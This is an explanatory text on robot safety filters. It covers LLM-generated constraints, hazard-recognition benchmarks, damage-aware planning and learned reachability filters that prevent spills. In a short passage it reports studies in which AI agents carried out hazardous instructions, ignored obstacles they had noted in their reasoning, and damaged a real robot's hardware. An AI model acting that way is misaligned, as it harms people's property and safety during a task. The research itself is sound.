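where $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the gripper's position relative to the centre and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the ellipsoid's half-widths. The language model's request for caution changes the speed limit. In one demonstration with a cup of water near some books, the researchers replaced $\alpha h$ by $h^2$ for ordinary motion and by $\tfrac{1}{4}h^2$ for cautious motion.

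Suppose $a$ is 0.2 m and the gripper approaches along the $x$ axis from 0.3 m, which again puts it 0.10 m from the boundary. Then $h = 1.5^2 - 1 = 1.25$, and approaching at 1 m/s lowers $h$ at a rate of 15 per second. The ordinary limit is $1.25^2/15$, or about 0.10 m/s, and the cautious limit is a quarter of that, about 0.03 m/s.

The gripper stays out of the forbidden region as long as it starts outside and the motors deliver the velocities the filter outputs. This guarantee covers the gripper's position but not its tilt. Forbidding rotation outright could leave the filter with no permissible action, so Brunke and colleagues only penalise it. The penalty lowered the gripper's median rotation speed by 75%, but a cup can still spill while turning slowly. Whether it spills also depends on how full it is and how the liquid moves, which would be hard to write as a boundary.

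### What the trials measured

The researchers tested the arm in three scenes, steering it by remote control. They ran each method five times on each of eight combinations of scene and held object, for 40 runs per method. The table shows the average share of time the arm violated at least one constraint.

| Objects on the table | Object in the gripper | No filter | Collision filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
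| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% |
| Laptop and books | Nothing | 36% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% |

With the full filter, the figure was 0% in every row. A collision filter was enough for the sponge and the empty gripper, but it hardly helped when the arm carried a candle near balloons.

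These percentages show that the filter enforced the constraints it received. They don't measure how often water spilled or something caught fire, and they don't count hazards that the language model missed. Violations without the filter were also far less common in a separate user study, in which people steered the arm to transport a bottle. In that study, the arm violated constraints 5% of the time without the filter and never with it. People completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, so the filter did not slow them down in this task.

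Brunke and colleagues also trained policies for five transport tasks in a real kitchen and ran five trials of each. The filter stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. Tasks like these are themselves unsafe, so the robot can prevent the damage only by failing the task.

Nothing in the scenes moved unless the arm moved it. If somebody put a second laptop on the table after the cameras had mapped the table, the filter would have no constraint for that laptop until the system updated its map.

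### How reliably language models name hazards

The filter can enforce only the constraints that the language model generates. Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a set of more than 50 constraints, which included objects and scenes absent from the robot experiments. They compared asking for all the constraints at once with asking about one pair of objects at a time. *Recall* is the share of the correct constraints that the model generates, and *precision* is the share of the generated constraints that are correct.

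| Method | Recall | Precision | Missed per 100 correct constraints | Needless constraints proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 78% | 29% | 22 | 191 |
| One pair at a time | 99% | 60% | 1 | 66 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. Asking about one pair at a time almost eliminated misses, but four in ten of the proposed constraints were still unnecessary. An unnecessary constraint may block off part of the tabletop, but that usually does less harm than a missed hazard. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the 99% figure is probably too high for an unfamiliar kitchen. For the robot experiments, they asked about each spatial relation several times and took the majority answer.

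Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests hazard recognition on a larger scale. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, together with "constitutions", written rules meant to guide a robot's decisions. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe its successor, ASIMOV-2.0. It has three parts:

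| Part | Material | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios based on records from US hospital emergency departments | Name the likeliest injury, judge its severity and predict how a proposed action would change the risk |
| Video | 287 generated videos, 5 to 10 seconds long, that go from safe to unsafe | Recognise the danger and find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury |
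| Constraints | 164 generated images, each with a stated physical limit | Point to objects or places that respect the limit, such as items light enough for the arm to lift |

One scenario describes a three-year-old who has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify poisoning as the most likely injury and then judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. Five people answered the questions for each written scenario and each video, and the researchers removed cases where the five disagreed too much.

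In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy at naming the most likely injury in written scenarios and 88.7% at judging whether a risk was highly severe. They were less accurate about the effects of actions, which a robot needs to predict to choose what to do about a hazard. The best scores were 74% for judging how an action would change the risk and 66% for judging how severe the most likely injury would be after the action.

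Models also did worse with images and video than with text. The gap between text and video was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's estimates of the last moment to intervene were off by 0.75 seconds on average. In the part on constraints, models violated the stated constraints in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when the constraint concerned the gripper's shape or type. For example, a simple clamp cannot hold an object whose off-centre weight will make it swing round. Models violated fewer constraints when they had more time to reason, and the models that Jindal and colleagues trained on examples of such reasoning outperformed all the others they tested.

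Brunke and colleagues' system gives its language model object names as text, the form of input that the ASIMOV-2.0 models handled best. But the earlier steps must still recognise the objects correctly. If the vision system labels a laptop as a tray, the language model may not identify the need to keep water away from it.

ASIMOV-2.0 provides only indirect evidence about fragile objects. Its scenarios come from injury records, so they would not include a broken vase that hurt nobody. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on scenarios it had helped generate, although people supplied the correct answers.

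The models in that comparison are now a year old. Google released a newer model for planning robot tasks, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that it outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, but their text gives no scores for either. They report 91.3% accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, at finding the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. An arm moving at 0.2 m/s travels about 19 cm in 0.96 seconds.

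Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot's actions. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that violate the robot's limits, triggering a protective stop in an emergency, withholding tasks that the robot's control model is unlikely to manage, and asking a person when an instruction or scene is unclear. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the new model is Google's safest for robotics so far. But the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, which includes areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage.

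### Knowing about a hazard and acting on it

A model that can name a hazard may still choose an unsafe action. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the AGENTSAFE benchmark, in which even models that perceived their surroundings well almost never refused hazardous instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports on an agent that discussed obstacles in its reasoning but then ignored them in its plans. It also covers an evaluation in which a frontier model directly controlled a real robot's gripper, and the researchers stopped the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

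In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 completed more planning tasks for simulated robots than any other model, but 40.99% of all its runs were both successful and unsafe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* reports that telling agents to think about safety made them safer on IS-Bench, which covers 161 household scenarios, but reduced task completion.

These results support the way Brunke and colleagues split the task. Their language model only has to identify water above a laptop as unsafe, and a separate filter turns that judgement into a limit on the motors. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with high-level reasoning about hazards and separate lower-level systems for physical safety, such as collision avoidance. However, the filter can't compensate if the model misses a hazard.

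### Deciding whether an obstacle merits a detour

Brunke and colleagues' filter enforces a spatial constraint even when violating it would do little damage. A robot that goes around every obstacle may waste a lot of time avoiding ones that don't matter. Kara's robot instead weighs the drawbacks of a detour against the damage it predicts from staying on its current path.

Suppose that a detour takes 12 seconds and that the robot has a 0.3 probability of hitting an object if it carries on. The owner considers a broken vase as bad as a delay of 100 seconds and a dented empty carton as bad as a delay of 5:

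| Object | Expected cost of carrying on | Cost of the detour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.3 × 100 = 30 seconds | 12 seconds | Go round |
| Empty carton | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 seconds | 12 seconds | Carry on |

The detour around the vase is worthwhile unless the probability of a collision is below 0.12, but the detour around the carton would not be worthwhile even if a collision were certain.

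Kara defines damage as harm to the robot or its mission. A robot using this definition could drive through a ceramic vase, since hitting something so light may do little harm to a heavy machine. To prevent side effects, the prediction would also have to include the loss to the vase's owner, as it does in the example above.

#### Training data

Kara started from two public datasets of robot sensor recordings, one of them made on farms. Neither dataset marks collisions, so Kara looked for unusual vibrations, changes of speed and inconsistent sensor readings that might indicate one, then used physical approximations and assumptions to estimate details such as the obstacle's hardness and the force of the impact. This produced 300 synthetic collision records.

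A linear regression predicts the damage score $D$ from the recorded features $X_1$ to $X_n$:

$$D = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \cdots + \beta_n X_n.$$

Kara used 80% of the records to fit the coefficients $\beta_0$ to $\beta_n$ and the rest to test them. The regression accounted for 91% of the variation in the damage scores ($R^2 = 0.91$). Because the records are synthetic, this mainly shows that the regression can reproduce the assumptions behind them. A robot deciding whether to risk a collision would also have to estimate two of the features, impact force and vibration after the impact, because it cannot measure them beforehand. In the sample records, the robot moves at 13 to 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, which is far too fast for a robot in a home.

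A second program sorts obstacles into five groups: holes, peaks, liquids, structures and other robots. The robot always avoids other robots, but Kara's rules let it drive through liquids. Driving through a liquid may not harm the robot, but the robot could carry spilled juice onto a rug.

#### Planner

The robot searches for a route by *particle swarm optimisation*. In Kara's comparison of planners, the swarm contained 50 candidate routes, or particles, each with three points between start and finish. Over ten rounds, every route $x$ changed by a step $v$:

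$$v \leftarrow wv + c_1r_1(p-x) + c_2r_2(g-x), \qquad x \leftarrow x+v.$$

The first term continues the previous step, the second pulls the route towards its own best version so far, $p$, and the third pulls it towards the best route that any particle has found, $g$. The weights $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of each term, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The damage-aware planner scores each route by a weighted sum of its length and total predicted damage, and discards routes whose damage exceeds a fixed maximum.

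Kara gives two rules for what to do at an obstacle. The first compares the extra time a new route would take with the predicted damage, as in the vase example. The second avoids the obstacle whenever the predicted damage exceeds a threshold, which can lead to a different choice. With a threshold of 20 seconds, the second rule would have the robot go round the vase even if that took ten minutes, and drive into the carton even to save half a second.

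#### Results

Kara tested the system in simulations at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs per scenario:

| Level | Success rate | Average time | Average path length | Average damage score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 98.5% | 12.3 s | 11.4 m | 0.12 |
| Corridors and denser obstacles | 93.2% | 15.6 s | 14.9 m | 0.35 |
| Narrow corridors and several rooms | 86.7% | 21.4 s | 18.6 m | 0.58 |

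A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal and kept damage below the allowed maximum, so successful runs could include collisions. In one of the hardest scenarios, the robot at the head of a group predicted the damage from hitting an obstacle in its corridor, rated turning back as worse, and deliberately drove into the obstacle.

Kara writes that such decisions let robots finish faster than robots that always avoided obstacles, but gives no times for the robots that always avoided them. The results therefore show that the system usually reaches its goal within the damage limit, but not how much time the damage predictions save. The tests used no physical robot, and Kara notes that the system performs less dependably in conditions unlike the training data.

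### Correcting locally or planning a new route

A filter like Brunke and colleagues' corrects the next small movement, while Kara's robot can look for another route to its goal. The filter reacts much faster. It recalculates its action 45 times a second, so a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels only about 1 cm between corrections. Kara timed several planners on five simulated maps, averaging ten runs on each:

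| Method | Planning time when successful | Maps solved |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial potential field | 1.4 to 3.9 s | 2 of 5 |
| Rapidly exploring random tree | 2.4 to 6.4 s | 5 of 5 |
| Probabilistic road map | 3.3 to 4.2 s | 4 of 5 |
| Particle swarm | 5.2 to 6.9 s | 4 of 5 |
| A-star | 5.3 to 12.3 s | 5 of 5 |

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would cover about 3 m while the particle swarm searched for a route. Faster code would shorten the delay, and a robot on wheels can often stop while it plans, but stopping suddenly is riskier for an arm carrying a full cup.

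The filter's speed helps only if its information is up to date. Suppose someone slides the laptop towards the gripper at 0.3 m/s when the forbidden region is 0.10 m away. With the 0.2 m/s limit from the earlier example, the arm would have to back away at 0.1 m/s. A filter that treats the laptop as stationary would let the arm approach at 0.2 m/s, and the gap would close at 0.5 m/s.

Local correction can also leave a robot stuck. If the policy keeps sending the cup straight at the column above the laptop, the filter slows the arm almost to a halt at the edge, which protects the laptop but keeps the cup from reaching its destination. The potential-field method in the table has a similar problem. It treats the goal as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it, so the robot gets stuck wherever these forces cancel out. Kara attributes the method's failures to this problem.

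A planner that considers the whole map can first move the cup away from its goal to get around the laptop. Planning can still fail, as the particle swarm did on the third map, probably because of narrow passages or densely packed obstacles. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that blocking unsafe actions inherently interrupts the task, and that household agents should deal with the hazard and then carry on. For example, the robot might ask someone to move the laptop. A designer could also use a filter to correct small movements and call the planner when the arm stops making progress.

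A new route may bring the robot close to other hazards. Suppose that the 12-second detour round the vase passes a lamp, with a 0.2 probability of breaking it and a penalty of 100 seconds if it breaks. The detour's expected penalty is now 12 + 20 = 32 seconds, slightly more than the 30 seconds for carrying on. Kara's rule for comparing the two options counts only the new route's time, distance or energy, so it would still choose the detour. Comparing them by the planner's own score, which includes predicted damage along the whole route, would correct the error. A robot taking a detour near people must also keep a safe distance from them, however quick the detour is.

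Local correction is less likely to steer the robot from one known hazard into another, because the filter checks all its constraints at every step. If the constraints conflict, though, there may be no movement that satisfies them all.

The two approaches also respond differently to wrong estimates of damage. Brunke and colleagues' filter doesn't need to estimate how bad a wet laptop would be, but it can't weigh a doubtful constraint against the value of the task. If an unnecessary constraint blocks the only route, the cup stays where it is, however urgently someone needs it. Kara's method can make that comparison, but only as accurately as it predicts the damage. In the earlier example, mistaking the vase for a carton raises the expected loss by 18 seconds, from 12 to 30, while mistaking the carton for a vase wastes 10.5 seconds.

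A robot that isn't sure what it sees can take both possibilities into account. If $q$ is the probability that the object is a vase, the expected cost of carrying on is

$$0.3\,\big(100q + 5(1-q)\big) = 1.5 + 28.5q.$$

This exceeds the 12-second detour once $q$ is above 0.37, so the robot should sometimes go round an object that is probably a carton. Kara suggests the simpler precaution of avoiding the obstacle whenever the model is too uncertain. That would protect the vase in this case, but only if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and 300 synthetic records provide little basis for reliable estimates in a real room.

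## A robot arm that predicts and prevents spills

Brunke and colleagues' filter can keep a cup of water from passing over a laptop, but it can't predict whether the water will spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that learns to predict spills from camera recordings. In the main test, a robot arm handles an open bag of Skittles (small round sweets).

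The filter has to act before a camera shows sweets on the table, because by then no action can prevent the spill. Once the arm has yanked up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will pour out of the open end even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag.

### From recordings to predictions

The researchers recorded the arm 1,300 times, with one camera on its wrist and another facing the scene. The arm moved at random in 1,000 recordings, grasped the bag without a spill in 150, and picked up the bag and spilled sweets in the other 150. The recordings of spills are necessary because a world model can't predict an outcome unless its training data contain something like it.

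The world model has two parts. An existing vision network, DINOv2, divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The numbers for all the patches form the image's latent. A second network takes the latents, arm positions and actions from the last three frames and predicts the next latent. Training adjusted this second network to reduce the difference between each predicted latent and the latent of the actual next image.

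The filter also needs a way to recognise a spill. In each recording with a spill, the lead author marked the frame where it began, which took about two and a half hours in total. A small network, the classifier, learned from these labels to give a latent $z$ a positive number $\ell(z)$ if no sweets had spilled and a negative number if some had. Because the classifier works on latents, it can also detect spills in futures that the world model predicts.

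### Finding the point of no return

The classifier defines the *failure set*, the states in which sweets have already spilled. The filter has to keep the arm out of the larger *unsafe set*, which also contains the states from which no action can prevent a spill. *Reachability analysis*, a method from control theory, works backwards from the failure set to the unsafe set. It gives every state a *safety value* $V$, defined by the safety Bellman equation:

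$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $z'$ is the latent that follows action $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the outcomes that the world model predicts. (The Skittles model predicts only one outcome, so it needs no average.) The maximum selects the action with the safest future. The minimum keeps the worst moment along the way, so the robot can't make up for a spill by doing well afterwards, as it could if it maximised an ordinary total of rewards. If $V(z)$ is negative, the sweets will spill whatever the arm does.

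The table applies the equation to four states of the bag, with invented numbers:

| State | $\ell$ | Best next state | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag lying on the table | 0.9 | The same | 0.9 |
| Bag half lifted by its closed end | 0.7 | Bag lying on the table | min(0.7, 0.9) = 0.7 |
| Sweets sliding towards the opening | 0.5 | Sweets spilled | min(0.5, −0.8) = −0.8 |
| Sweets spilled | −0.8 | The same | −0.8 |

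While the sweets are sliding, the classifier's output is still positive because nothing has left the bag, but the safety value is already negative because every action leads to a spill. This state is therefore in the unsafe set but not in the failure set.

The equation has a technical flaw, which is that it can have more than one solution. If $\ell$ never falls below −1, then $V = -1$ everywhere also satisfies it, and a filter using that solution would override every action. Nakamura and colleagues instead solve a discounted version,

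$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

with $\gamma = 0.9999$. This version has only one solution, and it barely changes the values in the table.

Each latent contains nearly 100,000 numbers per camera image, which makes it impossible to calculate the safety value exactly for every latent, so the researchers approximate it with reinforcement learning. One network learns the safety value, and another learns a *safety policy*, which chooses the action with the highest value. Both train on simulated runs inside the world model, so this stage doesn't involve spilling real sweets.

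When the arm is working, a person or a learned policy proposes an action 15 times a second. The filter predicts the next latent state and estimates its safety value. If the value is above 0.3, the arm carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. The threshold is above zero to leave room for error. Suppose the arm has half lifted the bag and the proposed action is to keep lifting. The predicted next state is the one with sliding sweets, which has a safety value of −0.8, so the safety policy takes over and lowers the bag.

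### Blocks that are bound to fall

The researchers first tried the method in a driving simulation simple enough to solve exactly. The safety policy avoided an obstacle from 240 of 250 starting positions where the car could still avoid it. A comparison policy that learned from the car's exact position instead of images succeeded from 246, so working from images reduced the success rate only slightly here.

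In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a filter that prevented all contact would have been useless. The researchers replayed a sequence of movements they knew was unsafe. The classifier flagged only step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value marked the situation unsafe at step 14, when the blocks had begun to tip and the arm could no longer keep them from falling.

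They then compared filters on a policy trained to lift the green block, with 50 runs per method. The rival method, SQRL, estimates the risk of a future violation and overrides an action when the risk exceeds a limit.

| Filter | Green block lifted safely | Red block fell | Task unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
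| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The unfiltered policy knocked over red blocks even though its reward included a penalty for doing so. The latent filter reduced these failures from 18 runs to 10 and left no task unfinished. SQRL came close to 10 failures only with a limit so strict that the arm rarely lifted the green block. With only fifty runs, luck may explain some of the difference between 18 and 10, but the difference in unfinished tasks is too large to be due to luck.

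### The Skittles trials

The researchers first used the filter on the real arm while a person steered it by remote control. The filter blocked the movement when the person pulled up sharply on the closed end of the bag, slowed the arm when the person moved the bag from side to side, and didn't intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

The researchers then applied the same filter to two policies trained by imitation. One had learned from 100 careful demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by the middle. The other had learned from 100 demonstrations of lifting it by the closed end. The researchers had sealed the bag from the inside for the second set, so those recordings contained no spills.

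| Policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unsafe demonstrations | 11 of 15 (73%) | 4 of 15 (about 26%) |
| Trained on careful demonstrations | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The remaining spills were also smaller. Without the filter, the unsafe policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the filter, three of its four spills were a single Skittle each, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The careful policy dropped one Skittle in its 15 runs, with or without the filter.

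These figures cover only runs in which the policy grasped the bag. They count spills rather than completed lifts, so a run in which the arm grasped the bag but never lifted it would count as spill-free.

### Preventing the spill and still lifting the bag

A later experiment measured both. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, gave the arm an imitation-trained policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to pick up the bag. They ran each method 20 times from each of three starting positions:

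| Filter | Spilled | Not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth correction | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but didn't increase the number of safe lifts, so overall it replaced spills with failed lifts. The safety policy aims only to stay as far from a spill as possible, so it tends to hold the bag down.

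The smooth filter looks for the smallest adequate change to the proposed action, like the control barrier functions described earlier:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \|a - a_{\text{task}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ge \alpha\big(V(z) - \epsilon\big).$$

$Q(z,a)$ is the safety value after action $a$, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin for error. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, limits how far an action may lower the safety value in one step. Suppose $V(z) = 0.8$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. An action then needs a value of at least $0.05 + 0.85 \times 0.75 \approx 0.69$. If lifting the bag has a value of 0.2, sliding it along the table 0.7 and holding still 0.8, then sliding and holding still are both acceptable. The filter chooses sliding if that is closer to the proposed movement. It can compare 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds.

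This required two changes in training. The original classifier jumped abruptly from positive to negative at the edge of the failure set, so almost every action looked equally safe until the last moment. The researchers used the same labels to train a classifier whose output changes gradually between safe and failed examples. Without it, the smooth filter lifted the bag safely in 38% of runs, no more often than the switching filter. The researchers also added the task policy's movements to the simulated runs, because a safety value learned only from cautious behaviour is unreliable for ordinary lifting.

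The improvement depended on the starting position. Smooth correction produced a safe lift every time where the unfiltered policy always spilled, but only 40% of the time where the policy varied its grasp and usually spilled. The corrections sometimes moved the arm into positions that the policy had not learned to handle, so it could not finish the task.

### Choosing what to avoid during operation

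The Skittles filter protects against one kind of failure, which the researchers choose before training. Protecting against another kind requires computing a new safety value. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure while the robot is in use, by showing it a picture of the outcome to avoid. In the experiment, an arm sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush, and the picture shows chocolates in a forbidden area.

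A measure of similarity between the present scene and the picture replaces the classifier, and the number $\ell$ falls as the two become more alike. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden outcome, so the safety value learns to take the picture as an input. Comparing raw latents worked badly because two scenes can look alike overall while the chocolates lie in different places. So the researchers trained a small additional network on 300 labelled recordings to measure similarity by the chocolates' positions.

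The researchers replayed 30 recordings in which the brush had pushed chocolates close to a forbidden area. For comparison, they trained three ordinary latent filters, each for a different fixed area, and used the one that best matched the picture of the forbidden area. *AnySafe* kept the chocolates out of the forbidden area more often than these filters did. In another test, where the picture showed an area between two of the fixed ones, only *AnySafe* detected the danger.

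This flexibility did not reduce safety in a driving simulation. *AnySafe* kept the car safe from 92.4% of starting positions, with obstacles in various places, while a filter trained for one central obstacle did so from 90.8%. However, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture resembles images from the training data. Their similarity network also learned only about positions, so it would need labels that describe damage to handle a picture of a broken cup.

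### Bags that looked familiar but moved differently

All the Skittles recordings showed a red bag on a wooden table. Nakamura and colleagues tested how far the filter would generalise by replaying a movement that they knew would cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a red bag on a black cloth.

The filter failed with M&Ms, which spilled from both the Classic and the Peanut bags. With the Classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it.

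The researchers suggest that the M&M bags looked familiar enough to the system but moved in unfamiliar ways. DINOv2 has learned from a very large range of images, and a visualisation showed that its latents were similar for all the bags. But M&M bags are stiffer and more papery than Skittles bags, and their contents differ in weight. The part of the world model that predicts movement had learned from only 1,300 recordings, all of Skittles bags, so it probably predicted that an M&M bag would behave the same way. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately.

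If they are right, better image recognition could even make the problem harder to notice. A strange-looking bag might make the robot more cautious, but this one looked like something it had handled many times.

### Treating uncertain predictions as unsafe

Gaps in the training data can make a filter either too cautious or too permissive. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' driving simulations, the world model's training data contained no right turns, so the filter marked positions as hopeless if only a right turn could save the car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the opposite error. The car in that study had never entered a certain forbidden area during training. When the researchers used the world model to simulate the car entering that area, it predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe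 place.

Researchers call such false predictions *hallucinations*. They are particularly dangerous for a safety filter because the Bellman equation uses the action with the best predicted outcome. If the model correctly predicts that 99 actions lead to a spill but wrongly predicts that the hundredth is safe, the safety policy will choose the hundredth. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same general problem, that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

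Seo and colleagues' remedy is to count an uncertain prediction as a failure. They train several small networks, five in the robot experiments, to predict the next latent, each from different random starting weights. Where training data are plentiful, the networks should agree, and elsewhere they may not. The uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

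where $p_k$ is the range of outcomes that network $k$ predicts, with their probabilities, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out these are. Take a simplified case with two networks and two outcomes. If both networks give a spill a probability of 50%, then $u = 0$, because they agree that the outcome is a matter of chance. If one is certain of a spill and the other is certain that there will be none, then $u = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The formula thus separates ignorance from chance.

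The filter then replaces $\ell(z)$ in the Bellman equation by

$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\bar{u} - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\bar{u}$ is the highest uncertainty that the filter accepts. Above that limit the second term is negative, so the prediction counts as a failure even if it shows no damage. Reachability analysis then steers the robot away from such predictions in advance, just as it does for spills.

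The researchers set the uncertainty limit by *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out examples to choose a threshold that keeps one kind of error below a chosen rate. For a robot playing Jenga, they used 30 held-out recordings. They found the uncertainty that 90% of the steps in each recording stayed below, then took the 28th smallest of these 30 values as the limit. A new run of the same kind should have at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps below the limit. This restricts false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of dangerous predictions the filter misses.

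Before the Jenga trial, Seo and colleagues tested the filter in simulation. An arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. They ran each method from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
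| Uncertain predictions count as unsafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, without separating ignorance from chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The new filter, which counts uncertainty as unsafe, had a third fewer failures than the original filter but overrode the policy about five times as often. The last row shows why it helps to separate uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. Without that step, the filter prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

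In the Jenga trial, the real arm replayed 50 sequences of movements that had previously brought down the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the new filter and in 82% with the original one, although the researchers had given the original a stricter threshold to help it intervene. Because a replay continues with the same movements whatever happens, the trial measures prevented collapses but provides little evidence of whether the robot could finish its turn. The blocks also stood in the same arrangement every time. The new filter could detect a very different arrangement as unfamiliar, but couldn't reliably keep it from collapsing.

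A filter that ignores chance can allow risky pours, because its safety value averages over possible outcomes. Suppose a pour has a 90% chance of ending well, with a value of 0.8, and a 10% chance of a spill, with a value of −0.8. The average is 0.64, well above a threshold of 0.3, so the filter allows the pour. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports a related problem in a simulation where a robot pours out blocks. The ordinary filter overestimated safety because it relied on an optimistic prediction, and it intervened too late when events turned out worse than predicted.

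### When the model is confident and wrong

The networks can agree on a wrong prediction because they all learn from the same recordings. A bag of M&Ms might pass Seo and colleagues' test, for example, because each network would have learned only how Skittles bags move.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrate the problem with a simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery area where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed when the car entered this area, and it stayed below the limit until the car hit an obstacle. Another adaptive filter, ACoFi, checks whether the safety value is consistent with the world model's predictions. It also missed the change, because the value and the predictions were consistent even though both were wrong about the car.

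Cao and Bansal compare the prediction with what actually happens. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the latent that the encoder computes from the new camera images:

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat{z}_t\|.$$

It uses recent errors to set a radius $q$ around the next prediction. It then searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value and bases its decision on that value:

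$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z).$$

Suppose the next prediction has a value of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15. If recent predictions were accurate, the radius is small and the lowest value within it might be 0.4, so the arm continues. If recent predictions were inaccurate, the radius is larger and might include a latent with a value of 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the safety policy takes over. At the start of a run, the filter has few prediction errors to use, so it begins with the largest radius it allows.

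The radius follows a rule much like the one Overman and Bayati used to adjust a penalty. In the experiments with robot arms, the filter targets a radius that covers 80% of errors. It raises this target by 4 percentage points after each error that falls outside the radius and lowers it by 1 point after each error that falls inside. In the slippery area the errors rose sharply, the radius grew, and the car turned away in time.

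In the second test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures of the methods they compared, with a similar success rate. They then disturbed the world model by changing the time between predictions or delaying the camera images. Under these disturbances, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures but often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most runs, though it left more unfinished than before. After the safety policy pulled the arm back, the task policy had to resume from a position it had not trained for. The same difficulty had limited smooth correction with the Skittles.

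For the third test, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. A tomato on the floor is both a task failure and a mess. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in all:

- In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. Seo and colleagues' filter and the new one continued to prevent many.
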